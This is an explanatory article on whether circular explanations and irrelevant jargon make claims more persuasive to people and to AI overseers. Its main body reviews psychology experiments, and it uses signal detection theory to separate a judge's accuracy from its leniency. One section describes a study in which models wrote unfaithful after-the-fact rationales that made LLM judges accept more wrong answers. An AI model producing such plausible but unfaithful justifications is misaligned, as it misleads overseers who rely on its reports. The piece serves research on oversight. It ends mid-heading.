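# Do pseudo-mechanistic justifications make false claims more persuasive to language models and human overseers?

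## What a pseudo-mechanistic justification is and how its effect is measured

A pseudo-mechanistic justification is text that supports a claim by appearing to explain how a cause produces an effect, although the explanation is circular, irrelevant to the claim or false. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) defines a real mechanism as a sequence of finer causal steps between the cause and the effect. Psychologists have studied since at least 2008 whether empty or irrelevant technical text, most often neuroscience, makes people think better of an explanation. The question now also matters for artificial intelligence, because people and AI models routinely decide whether to accept answers that other AI models wrote, and those answers often include reasons.

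### A false claim written four ways, and a true one

One example from Vasil and Lombrozo's materials is the claim that raising twins makes people better at detecting an approaching tsunami early. The two psychologists chose pairs of facts with no obvious causal link, and the claim is assumed to be false for this example. An experimenter could write it in the first four ways below and pair it with a true claim.

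| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare | Raising twins helps people detect an approaching tsunami early. |
| Circular | Raising twins helps people detect an approaching tsunami early, because parents of twins notice sooner than others that a tsunami is coming. |
| Technical detail | Raising twins helps people detect an approaching tsunami early, because parents of twins, whose visual cortex processes signals from the retina, notice sooner than others that a tsunami is coming. |
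| False mechanism | Raising twins helps people detect an approaching tsunami early, because telling two similar children apart every day sharpens the eye for small differences, including the small changes in the surroundings that precede the wave. |
| True claim, true mechanism | Giving birth in the First Clinic of the Vienna General Hospital raised a woman's risk of puerperal fever, because doctors carried infectious matter on their hands from autopsies to deliveries. |

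Comparing the circular version with the bare one isolates the effect of an explanation's form, since the circular version adds a "because" and some extra words but no cause. The technical version keeps the circular reasoning and adds a true fact about the brain that is unrelated to tsunamis, so any difference between the technical and circular versions comes from that detail.

The effect of adding jargon could also come from the added length. To address this, Cruz and Lombrozo inserted jargon in two ways in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*. One of their topics is candy that gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation says, in effect, that crushed candy can produce light. In one jargon version, they added a mention of colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves, which made the text longer. In the other, they replaced the plain words with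 technical ones and kept the length about the same.

Unlike the technical version, the false mechanism has causal steps that a reader can follow from twins to tsunami, and each step sounds possible. Vasil and Lombrozo also wrote an intermediate text, which they call a mechanism pointer. It states that a multi-step pathway connects the two things but barely describes the pathway. A reader who responds as strongly to the pointer as to the full mechanism is responding more to the claim that a mechanism exists than to its content.

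The true claim is there because an effect on false claims alone is ambiguous. Someone who believes the tsunami claim more readily once it has a mechanism may have become worse at telling truth from falsehood, or may simply agree more with everything that has a mechanism. To find out which, the experimenter needs the true claim in a bare version too, which makes four cells: true and false, with and without a mechanism. (One claim about twins and one about a Viennese hospital are a poor match, of course. A real experiment needs many claims on each side.)

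### Satisfaction, belief and acceptance

Readers can judge one of these sentences in at least three ways: how good the explanation is, whether the claim is true, and whether to accept it as an answer. Studies often use one of these judgments as a proxy for another, but Vasil and Lombrozo measured the first two separately. One group of participants rated how good an explanation "because they are raising twins" was, from 1 to 9, and another group rated whether a causal relationship existed at all, on a scale of the same length.

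People can believe a causal claim without having a satisfying explanation of it, or find an explanation satisfying without believing it. Expectant mothers in Vienna begged for places in the Second Clinic, where fewer than 4% of women died of puerperal fever, against 10% in the First. They believed that the choice of clinic affected their risk, though nobody could yet explain why. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) illustrates the opposite case with two people who fall ill after eating mushrooms they picked. If CIA agents had poisoned their wine, that would explain the illness perfectly, but no sensible person infers it. Philosophers following Peter Lipton call such an explanation "lovely", meaning that it would give great understanding if it were true, and contrast it with a "likely" one. The stock example of a likely explanation that isn't lovely is that opium puts people to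 sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Gijsbers also argues that detail increases an explanation's loveliness but reduces its likeliness. A definite causal mechanism explains more than a vague account, but because it is more specific, it is less likely to be true, other things being equal. If C is the claim and M the mechanism, C and M together cannot be more probable than C alone. So a reader who finds the twins story with its mechanism more believable than the claim alone has made a mistake in probability.

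A mechanism can sometimes justify more belief in the claim itself. A reader may doubt the tsunami claim mainly because they can't think of any way twins could lead to tsunamis, so a proposed mechanism gives them some reason to believe it. How strong that reason is depends on who supplied the mechanism. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on C by the probability that the writer would offer M if C were true, divided by the probability that the writer would offer M if C were false. If the writer can produce a fluent mechanism for any claim, that ratio is close to 1, and the reader's belief should barely change.

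Philosophers have long disputed whether a good explanation is evidence of truth. Many hold that explanatory success is a fallible sign of truth, and infer the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out the standard objection, from Bas van Fraassen, that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". The same problem arises when a reader gets one answer with one explanation, because the reader has no other explanation to compare it with.

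This limits what ratings of explanations can show. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, asked people how much insight they gained from single-sentence explanations of how vocal cords change pitch. One version just reworded the change of pitch. Another restated it in physics terms, as a change in the frequency of vibrations in the air, and a third gave the actual mechanism, in which throat muscles stretch or shorten the cords. But readers already know that vocal cords change pitch, so a high rating for the physics version can't mean that they came to believe something false. Meyer and Keil even doubt that such a rating is a mistake. They argue that readers can learn from the physics version, though it is circular, at what level to look for the real explanation.

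Acceptance differs from belief because it involves a threshold. A reviewer who thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right might accept it in a pub quiz but reject it in a hospital. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, cite a legal parallel in which instructions on the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

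### Overseers and what they read

An overseer is a person or model that decides whether to accept an AI system's output. Some overseers are large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on vast amounts of text to write text. Developers increasingly use LLMs to grade or accept other models' answers during training and testing. An LLM in this role is called an LLM judge.

A rationale is the reasons a model gives for its answer, which the overseer reads beside that answer. The model can write its rationale before the answer, as a reasoning trace, or afterwards, as a justification. A justification may have no connection to how the answer came about. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced one set of rationales by giving a model an image, a question and a finished answer, right or wrong, with the instruction "Write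 as if you arrived at the answer yourself." Such a rationale may well be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. As a control, Cai and colleagues also wrote a vacuous explanation, a paragraph about "key visual elements" and "contextual clues" that would fit any picture and supports no particular answer. It plays roughly the same role in their experiment as the circular version does for the tsunami claim.

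Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that a judge who could not find the flaw in a false mechanism without help will recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

An overseer with an answer key could ignore rationales. The judges in Cai and colleagues' experiment had the image and the question but no reference answer. A human overseer is often worse off, because checking a medical or mathematical answer may take knowledge that the overseer lacks. Cruz and Lombrozo describe a similar problem for laypeople who read about science. Laypeople have to rely on experts because nobody can know everything, and they lack the training to assess the experts' explanations directly, so they use cues such as technical vocabulary. This cue is sensible because expert communities do talk that way and people need years to learn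 to join in. But a language model can write like a molecular biologist on request, even when its answer is wrong, which probably makes the cue much less informative than it was. Overseers facing questions beyond their own competence need the most help and have the least other evidence to use.

### Separating skill from leniency

If rationales make an overseer accept more wrong answers, the overseer may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or may have become more willing to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Signal detection theory measures these two effects separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who oversee AI, and Cai and colleagues applied it to model judges.

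The theory assumes that each answer gives the overseer some impression of correctness. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curve for right answers overlaps with the bell curve for wrong ones. The overseer accepts every answer whose impression exceeds a cut-off. Accepting a right answer is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov's formulas are then:

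d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, is discriminability: the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. An overseer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. The second, c, is the acceptance criterion, the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the curves. A negative c means a leaning towards "correct", whatever the truth. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Cai and colleagues write the formulas with rejection rates, which comes to the same thing because z(1 − p) = −z(p).)

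Take an invented reviewer who judges 100 right and 100 wrong answers without explanations, and then a comparable batch with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 62.5% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.64 |

Without explanations, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Their difference gives d′, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives c. With explanations, the two values are 1.036 and 0.253. The reviewer is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones but is much more willing to accept both. Accuracy barely changes because the reviewer accepts 15 more right answers, which nearly offset the 20 additional wrong ones. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern on average across 14 model judges.

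Accuracy can even rise when the reviewer accepts a larger share of wrong answers. If nine answers in ten are right, which is not unusual for a good model on ordinary questions, the same two pairs of rates give the reviewer an accuracy of 69% without explanations and 80.5% with them. A team that tracked only accuracy would conclude that explanations help, even though the share of wrong answers the reviewer accepted had risen by half. Accuracy can also differ when the ability to tell right from wrong answers is the same. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people score 84% and 74% on a memory test, but both have a d′ of 2.0 and the second merely says "yes" more often.

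The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that this assumption can't be tested with yes/no data. It can be tested with graded verdicts, such as "probably correct" and "definitely correct". If the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion even when the overlap between the curves stays the same. The formula also fails when an overseer accepts every right answer or no wrong ones, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. One common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of right answers and to the number of wrong answers.

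If the two batches of 100 are treated as independent, the standard error of the change in d′ for the invented reviewer is about 0.27. The shift in c, at half a standard deviation, is clearly more than noise. The evidence that d′ stayed constant is much weaker, because a real loss or gain of 0.4 could easily go undetected. Showing that discriminability did not change therefore takes many more judgments than showing that the criterion moved.

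A lower c also doesn't show why the reviewer accepted more answers. The reviewer may have relaxed the cut-off, or the explanations may have made right and wrong answers alike seem more correct while the cut-off stayed the same. Accept/reject decisions look identical in the two cases. In either case, a sufficiently stricter cut-off would restore the original 70 and 40, whereas no cut-off could restore both if d′ had fallen.

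## Experiments on people: irrelevant technical detail and ratings of explanations

Most of the evidence on how irrelevant technical text affects people comes from experiments with neuroscience. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each followed by an explanation, and asked them to rate how satisfying the explanation was from −3 to +3. Each explanation had four versions: good or circular, with or without a fact about the brain. The good versions usually gave the researchers' own reason for the finding. The brain fact never contributed to the reasoning. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) explain that it mostly translated part of the finding into brain terms. For example, a phrase about how people process faces became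 one about how the brain's "fusiform face area" responds to faces.

### The 2008 study

One of the 18 findings is the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, so someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people do, when the true figure is 50%. The good explanation is that people have trouble taking another point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one is that "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", which only restates the finding. The neuroscience versions of both explanations began with the same information, that brain scans trace the curse to "frontal lobe brain circuitry" that plays a part in self-knowledge.

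The readers were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts. Each novice or expert saw either only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it. The students saw both kinds because there were so few students. The novices' average ratings were as follows.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
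| Circular explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

Adding the brain fact barely changed ratings of good explanations, but it raised ratings of circular ones from clearly unsatisfying to just above neutral. The students also rated circular explanations that mentioned the brain higher than those that didn't. The experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the irrelevant brain fact.

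In signal detection terms, irrelevant technical detail seems to have made the novices worse at telling good explanations from circular ones, not just more lenient. The gap between their ratings of the two shrank from 1.59 points to 0.74. In most of the later experiments, however, the detail raised ratings of good and circular explanations by similar amounts, which suggests that it doesn't generally make readers worse at telling them apart.

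### Length, position and jargon

The versions in the 2008 study differed in more than whether they mentioned the brain. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues pointed out in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015) that the neuroscience versions were longer and that adding the brain fact changed the grammar around it. In the plain circular version, the restatement came straight after "because", where it is easy to see that it explains nothing. In the neuroscience version, the brain circuitry came after "because" and the restatement became a separate sentence, so a reader could more easily miss the circularity. This change in wording could raise the ratings of circular explanations and leave those of good ones unchanged, even if mentioning the brain had no special appeal.

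Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanation intact and added an irrelevant fact about the brain in a separate sentence at the end. In their first experiment, 91 students at Villanova University rated explanations of all 18 findings, and each student saw every type of explanation. The extra sentence raised ratings by 0.88 of a point on a seven-point scale, for good and circular explanations alike, while replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised them by 0.70.

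Three more experiments tested whether any extra sentence would have the same effect as a neuroscience one. One of the findings being explained concerned mental rotation, the ability to turn an object around in the mind. The neuroscience sentence mentioned a circuit in the parietal and occipital lobes, the social science sentence mentioned that industrialisation affects how people perceive complex objects, and the "hard science" sentence mentioned a gene whose variants correlate with performance on the task. Compared with no extra sentence, neuroscience raised ratings by 0.48 of a point, and social science raised them by 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Explanations with neuroscience were rated 0.29 to 0.53 of a point higher than those with social science in the three experiments, and about a third of a point higher than those with hard science in both experiments that included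 it. When a separate group of students judged the quality of the sentences alone, they rated the hard science ones slightly above the neuroscience ones.

The brain sentence gives no reason why the finding occurs, and a circular explanation remains circular when the sentence is added. But preferring the explanation with the sentence isn't obviously a mistake. A fact about the parietal lobe concerns the organ that does mental rotation, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concede that relevance could reasonably count as part of an argument's quality.

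They also gave the students reasoning puzzles, such as one in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least some of the puzzles were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But adding brain sentences raised their ratings about as much as it raised everyone else's.

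Matching lengths by adding material from other fields may lead readers to mark an explanation down for an off-topic sentence about industrialisation. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, avoided this problem by cutting the neuroscience versions to the length of the plain ones and, separately, padding the plain versions with more psychological wording. Students and paid online workers then rated explanations of four of the original 18 findings. Longer explanations scored 0.22 of a point higher than shorter ones, and explanations with neuroscience scored 0.23 higher than those without. The two effects were independent, and neither depended on whether the explanation was good.

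The 2008 study compared long texts that had neuroscience with short texts that lacked it, so its result should include the effects of both neuroscience and length. Together these effects add up to 0.45 of a point, close to the novices' difference of 0.47 in 2008, averaged over good and circular explanations. This suggests that about half of the original effect was a preference for longer text.

In another experiment, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether the technical vocabulary mattered. One set of explanations used plain terms such as "brain scans" and "visual area", and the other used terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". (Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks brain activity.) Readers rated the two sets equally, and rated both higher than explanations that did not mention the brain. The second comparison is a bit weaker because the ratings of explanations without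 the brain came from the earlier experiment. Still, for this kind of material, a plain reference to the brain seems to be enough to raise ratings.

They also asked about 260 people to choose between a good and a circular explanation of the same finding, or to call them equal.

| Which explanations mentioned the brain | Choices of the good explanation |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
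| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

Weisberg and colleagues take the low figure in the last row as a sign that neuroscience interferes with people's ability to tell good explanations from bad. But people did no worse when both explanations mentioned the brain than when neither did, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of ability. A simpler account is that any mention of the brain raises an explanation's rating by a fixed amount. The increase cancels out when both explanations mention the brain, but makes people less accurate when only the circular one does. An overseer comparing two answers would then be most likely to be misled when only the wrong answer includes technical detail.

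Participants also explained their choices in writing. In the two conditions with neuroscience, 58% of these comments used a brain-related term, and 84% of the comments that referred to the brain counted this in the explanation's favour. One person wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another objected to "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes". The students relied on the brain more than the online workers did, and accounted for most of the drop in the last row. Among the online workers alone, the difference between the last two rows was not significant.

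### Other sciences and trained readers

If readers like brain facts because these describe a more basic level than psychology does, chemistry should make explanations in biology more appealing in the same way. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (2016). They ordered six sciences from least to most basic: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. They wrote explanations for 24 findings, four from each science. Some explanations used only terms from the finding's own science, and others added reductive detail from the next more basic one. For physics, the added detail described smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions for each finding differed in length by at most four words, and experts in each field confirmed that the added detail explained nothing.

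The 259 participants rated explanations with reductive detail 1.26 on average, on the same scale from −3 to +3, and those without it 1.04. As expected, reductive detail raised ratings in five of the sciences, but in social science, where the detail was psychological, it lowered them slightly. The effect was statistically significant on its own only in psychology, and was marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. The evidence for a general preference for reductive detail therefore depends on pooling the sciences, and the 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect, 0.02 to 0.42 points, almost includes zero.

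One of the biological items also shows how hard it is to write an irrelevant detail. Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they bob faster when another male is nearby, even with no female there. The good explanation is that they are defending territory and the bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad explanation omits this and gives only the fact that males bob their heads in the mating season. The reductive version of the bad explanation then adds, "Aggressive behavior is known to be associated with elevated levels of testosterone". This gives a reader who had not thought of aggression a strong hint of the real reason, and the reader might sensibly rate the explanation higher. Weisberg and colleagues acknowledge the general objection that added details may have improved some explanations, despite the experts' verdict. This could inflate the effect, particularly for bad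 explanations, which have more to gain from a hint.

The 2008 result for experts raised the question of how far training protects people. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2019), in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?*, recruited 580 people with graduate-level training in the same six sciences or in philosophy. They were much better than the 2016 participants at telling good explanations from bad ones, rating good ones 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap of 2.19 points compared with 1.23 in 2016. But training protected scientists against the appeal of reductive detail only in their own field. A chemist reviewing an answer about psychology may not resist it much better than a layperson.

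### Evidence against the effect

The evidence on pictures is the weakest in this literature. Another 2008 experiment appeared to show that people find an article's reasoning more credible when it comes with a brain scan than with a bar chart or no picture. Critics noted that the scan and the chart did not always contain the same information. For example, one invented article argued that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. The scans showed that the active areas had similar shapes and positions, which supports the argument a little more than a chart of total activity does.

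Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the brain-image study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. With the original data included, the effect of the image was 0.07 points on a four-point scale, though they did reproduce the effect of neuroscience text. In the Villanova experiment, too, adding a scan to the brain sentence raised ratings by a negligible 0.05 points. Brain images probably did not cause the 2008 results, which involved no pictures.

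The text effect has also failed to appear in some studies. From 2008 onwards, Julia Fischer used the curse of knowledge example in a course on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Biology and biochemistry students each rated one of the four versions on a scale from −2 to +2. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratings of 887 students.

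| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Here the brain fact lowered the good explanation's rating by more than half a point and barely changed the circular one's. This is closer to the response of the 2008 experts than to that of the novices. The results differed a lot from one year's class to the next, and the overall pattern became stable only after about 400 students, far more than the 22 students and 81 novices in the 2008 study.

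Väth and colleagues then ran a preregistered online study, with the hypotheses and analysis plan filed in advance. It covered all 18 findings and had 430 participants, ranging from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. This time the brain facts raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. The coefficients of their statistical model imply that it disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience. As in the Villanova experiments, the effect did not depend on whether the explanation was good or circular.

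The two studies by Väth and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. In the online study, participants with about the same education as the Göttingen students also liked the good explanation of the curse of knowledge best without neuroscience. So the classroom result may come mostly from that item and from students who already knew some biology. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and circular explanations. This variation is also a problem for the experiments that support the effect, because an average over a few findings can change considerably when the experimenters choose different ones. Weisberg and colleagues used only four findings, and for one of them the brain fact slightly lowered ratings.

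The most direct challenge to the claim that reductive detail helps in every science comes from Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* They ran three preregistered online experiments with materials and procedures similar, and in some cases identical, to those of the 2016 study, and could not reproduce the effect. They suggest that the effect is weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. A weaker effect fits the 2016 data well, since the confidence interval allowed for an effect close to zero. The evidence for a general reductive effect is now thin, and clearly weaker than the evidence for an effect of neuroscience in explanations of psychology.

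### How large the effect is, and on which measures

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, all laypeople in the relevant field. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of explanations by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples; 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with neuroscience would be higher than about 60% of the ratings without it.

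The experiments behind this average varied a lot in their results. I², the estimated share of the variation between experiments that is not due to chance, was 87.2%. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall, ran from −0.22 to 0.72. A new experiment could therefore find a strong effect, no effect or a small one in the opposite direction, so the Göttingen classroom result is not very unusual. Excluding eight outlying experiments lowers the average to 0.20 and I² to 43.5%, and narrows the prediction interval to 0.00–0.40.

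The true average may be even lower. There were fewer small experiments with null results than expected, which suggests that some were never published. Bennett and McLaughlin knew of four unpublished studies, and only one had found a significant effect. When an experiment had several neuroscience conditions, they used the strongest, which could raise the estimate. But they averaged over good and circular explanations, so the estimate would understate any larger effect on circular ones. They found no clear sign that the effect had faded since 2008. The estimated decline was about 0.01 standard deviations a year, and the data were also consistent with no decline.

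Another way to judge the size of the irrelevant detail's effect is to compare it with the effect of a real reason. All the studies in the next table used seven-point scales.

| Study | Good over bad explanation | With irrelevant detail over without |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 study, novices | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, first experiment | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, second experiment | 0.80 | 0.48 |
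| Weisberg and colleagues, length controlled | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Hopkins and colleagues, six sciences, length controlled | 1.23 | 0.22 |

Readers preferred good explanations in every case, and in all but one case a real reason raised ratings more than irrelevant technical detail did. When the experimenters controlled for length, it raised them at least three times as much. But the gap between good and bad explanations is smaller than one might hope, given that the bad ones explain nothing, and the quarter of a point that irrelevant detail adds is enough to change which explanation rates higher when the ratings are close.

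The design of an experiment accounts for some of the variation. Without the outliers, the effect averaged 0.28 when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 when each person saw only one kind. Someone who has just read a plain explanation can notice that the one with the brain fact offers more. Bennett and McLaughlin cite an experiment by Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, in which a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation when it came after a version without one, and had no effect when it came first. The effect of design also weakens a comparison within the 2008 study. The neuroscience students seemed even more susceptible than the novices, but they were also the only group who saw both kinds of explanation.

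Text had a larger effect than images, which is consistent with the failed replications. A likely reason is that the images usually accompanied articles that were already about neuroscience, so they added little. A sentence about the brain adds neuroscience to a psychological explanation that had none.

For oversight, the most important difference is between liking an explanation and agreeing with a claim. The average effect was 0.28 on participants' ratings of satisfaction, quality or their own understanding, and 0.09 on their ratings of how convincing the material was or how far they agreed with it. Bennett and McLaughlin suggest that irrelevant neuroscience changes how readers feel about a text much more than how they assess its content. They cite an experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah in which neuroscience raised readers' sense of understanding a study by 0.94 standard deviations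 but did not make the study more convincing or change how well readers spotted a flaw in it.

This contrast calls for caution, partly because Bennett and McLaughlin noticed it only after seeing the data. Also, 11 of the 18 experiments on convincingness were the brain-image study and its replications, so the small effect could partly reflect the use of pictures rather than the question participants answered. The other seven experiments also gave effects close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.12, which makes this explanation less likely, though seven is a small number of experiments.

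Jury verdicts are a different kind of outcome because brain evidence can push them in either direction. In most of the mock trials, the defendant had committed a violent crime and the defence offered evidence of a brain abnormality. Jurors may conclude that such a person is less to blame, which favours a lighter sentence, but also more likely to offend again, which favours a longer one. These effects can cancel out, so a small average effect on verdicts is poor evidence that jurors ignored the neuroscience. In one of these studies, neuroscience led participants to give longer sentences when they had read that prison was there to protect the public or rehabilitate the offender, and shorter ones when the stated purpose was retribution. In others, mock jurors who saw brain evidence chose life imprisonment over the death penalty more often.

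The experiments with the largest effects presented the claims as true. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues told their students that every finding came from "solid, replicable research" and that only the explanations varied in quality. Hopkins and colleagues used almost the same instructions. The findings were also real, so high ratings here, as in Meyer and Keil's vocal cord example, cannot show that anyone came to believe a false claim.

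## Why technical wording makes weak explanations satisfying

Cruz and Lombrozo, whose 2025 paper reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people, argue that readers notice when an explanation has a gap, but if it also contains jargon they don't understand, they assume the jargon fills the gap. Irrelevant technical detail could also raise ratings for simpler reasons. Readers might like longer texts, or trust an author who sounds like an expert.

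### Jargon in circular, minimal and complete explanations

In each of the first three experiments, more than 700 people read short explanations of three unfamiliar phenomena, including the candy that gives off light when crushed. One explanation used plain words, one had jargon added, and one had jargon in place of some plain words. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 on how satisfying and how comprehensible it was.

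The experiments used explanations that differed in completeness. Unlike the circular explanation of the candy, the complete one gives the steps: crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which discharges energy, and this energy is absorbed and then re-emitted as visible light. The minimal explanations give only part of a mechanism. For example, the one for how scented candles could cause bladder cancer mentions "a series of physical, chemical and biological changes" that end in uncontrolled cell replication.

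| Explanation | Satisfaction in plain words | Added jargon: satisfaction | Added jargon: comprehensibility | Substituted jargon: satisfaction | Substituted jargon: comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.55 | −0.39 | −0.83 |

(Changes of 0.10 or less are not statistically significant. All the others are.)

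Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it made no explanation easier to understand. When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, readers found the text harder to follow but more satisfying. A circular explanation with added jargon still scored only about 3.5, below the midpoint of the scale and below a minimal explanation in plain words.

These results also reconcile two lines of research that had seemed to conflict. Science communication researchers had found that jargon puts readers off, but they had mostly replaced words in fairly complete texts and asked how comprehensible the result was. The psychologists who found that jargon appeals to readers had mostly added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were.

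### How readers fill the gap

In the next experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo asked 1,014 people directly whether an explanation had gaps, meaning it lacked information needed to be complete. Half read circular explanations and half read complete ones. Adding jargon raised satisfaction with the circular explanations by 0.80 points but did not change satisfaction with the complete ones. It also made the explanations seem to have fewer gaps, especially the circular ones.

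A mediation analysis estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. Here, it multiplies jargon's effect on perceived gaps by the change in satisfaction associated with each extra point of perceived gaps, holding jargon constant. For the circular explanations, this product was 0.48 of a point, leaving another 0.37 of jargon's effect unexplained. Perceived gaps therefore seem to account for slightly more than half of jargon's effect on satisfaction.

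Some readers may have understood the jargon and learned something from it. To rule this out, Cruz and Lombrozo invented words. In an explanation of why food waste in landfills produces greenhouse gases, they replaced "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" with "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Among 509 readers, the invented words still made circular explanations more satisfying. Changes in the gaps readers perceived accounted for 0.32 of a point of this increase, and the remaining 0.10 could be chance.

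Another 1,012 people each rated one explanation presented as a social media post, and some of the posts contained jargon such as "bensatonicity". Jargon lowered perceived gaps in the explanation by 0.44, and each point of perceived gaps lowered satisfaction by 0.65. Jargon therefore raised satisfaction by 0.29 through reducing perceived gaps, and its remaining effect on satisfaction was almost exactly zero.

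Nobody can learn how landfills work from the invented word "egenacidosis", so at least part of the satisfaction must be an illusion. But the invented words had a total effect of only 0.3 to 0.4 of a point, at most about half the effect of real jargon. This comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways too. Still, real terms may add to the satisfaction in a way that invented ones can't, perhaps because readers recognise parts of them, such as the word "repair" in "base excision repair".

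A more general weakness of the mediation analysis is that participants rated gaps and satisfaction one after the other, and both ratings may express the same overall impression. If jargon impressed readers for some unrelated reason, and this led them to report fewer gaps, the results would be much the same. The experiments on remedies provide better evidence because they tried to change how large the gap seemed.

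### Length, expertise and more basic sciences

A preference for longer text can't explain the result. Substituting jargon in the circular explanations raised satisfaction by 0.40 points while keeping their length about the same. Adding jargon to the complete explanations made them about 40% longer but didn't raise satisfaction. Length may account for some of the 0.28-point difference between added and substituted jargon in circular explanations.

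Jargon might also make an explanation more satisfying by making its author seem more expert, but Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that this can't be the whole cause. Jargon made the author seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, but it made only the circular ones more satisfying.

Another explanation is possible, because jargon also makes text harder to follow. In the first three experiments, added jargon lowered the comprehensibility of complete explanations by 0.55 of a point but that of circular ones by only 0.10. If readers reward expertise and penalise difficulty, these effects could cancel out in complete explanations and leave a net gain in circular ones, without readers thinking about gaps. The best evidence against this comes from the substituted jargon, which lowered the comprehensibility of circular explanations by 0.48, not much less than the 0.60 by which added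 jargon lowered that of minimal ones. Yet satisfaction rose by 0.40 in the circular case and didn't change in the minimal one. This makes the alternative less likely but doesn't quite rule it out, since jargon raised perceived expertise somewhat more for circular explanations than for complete ones.

The results count against the idea that jargon satisfies readers because they prefer explanations that draw on more basic sciences. That preference could explain the candy example, where the jargon version mentions charged leptons, a class of particles that includes electrons. But the complete explanations with jargon also referred to smaller and more basic things, such as damage to DNA, and readers liked them no better. The invented words are weaker evidence against the idea. "Egenacidosis" belongs to no science, but readers may well have taken it for chemistry because of how it sounds.

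### The assumption that authors stay relevant

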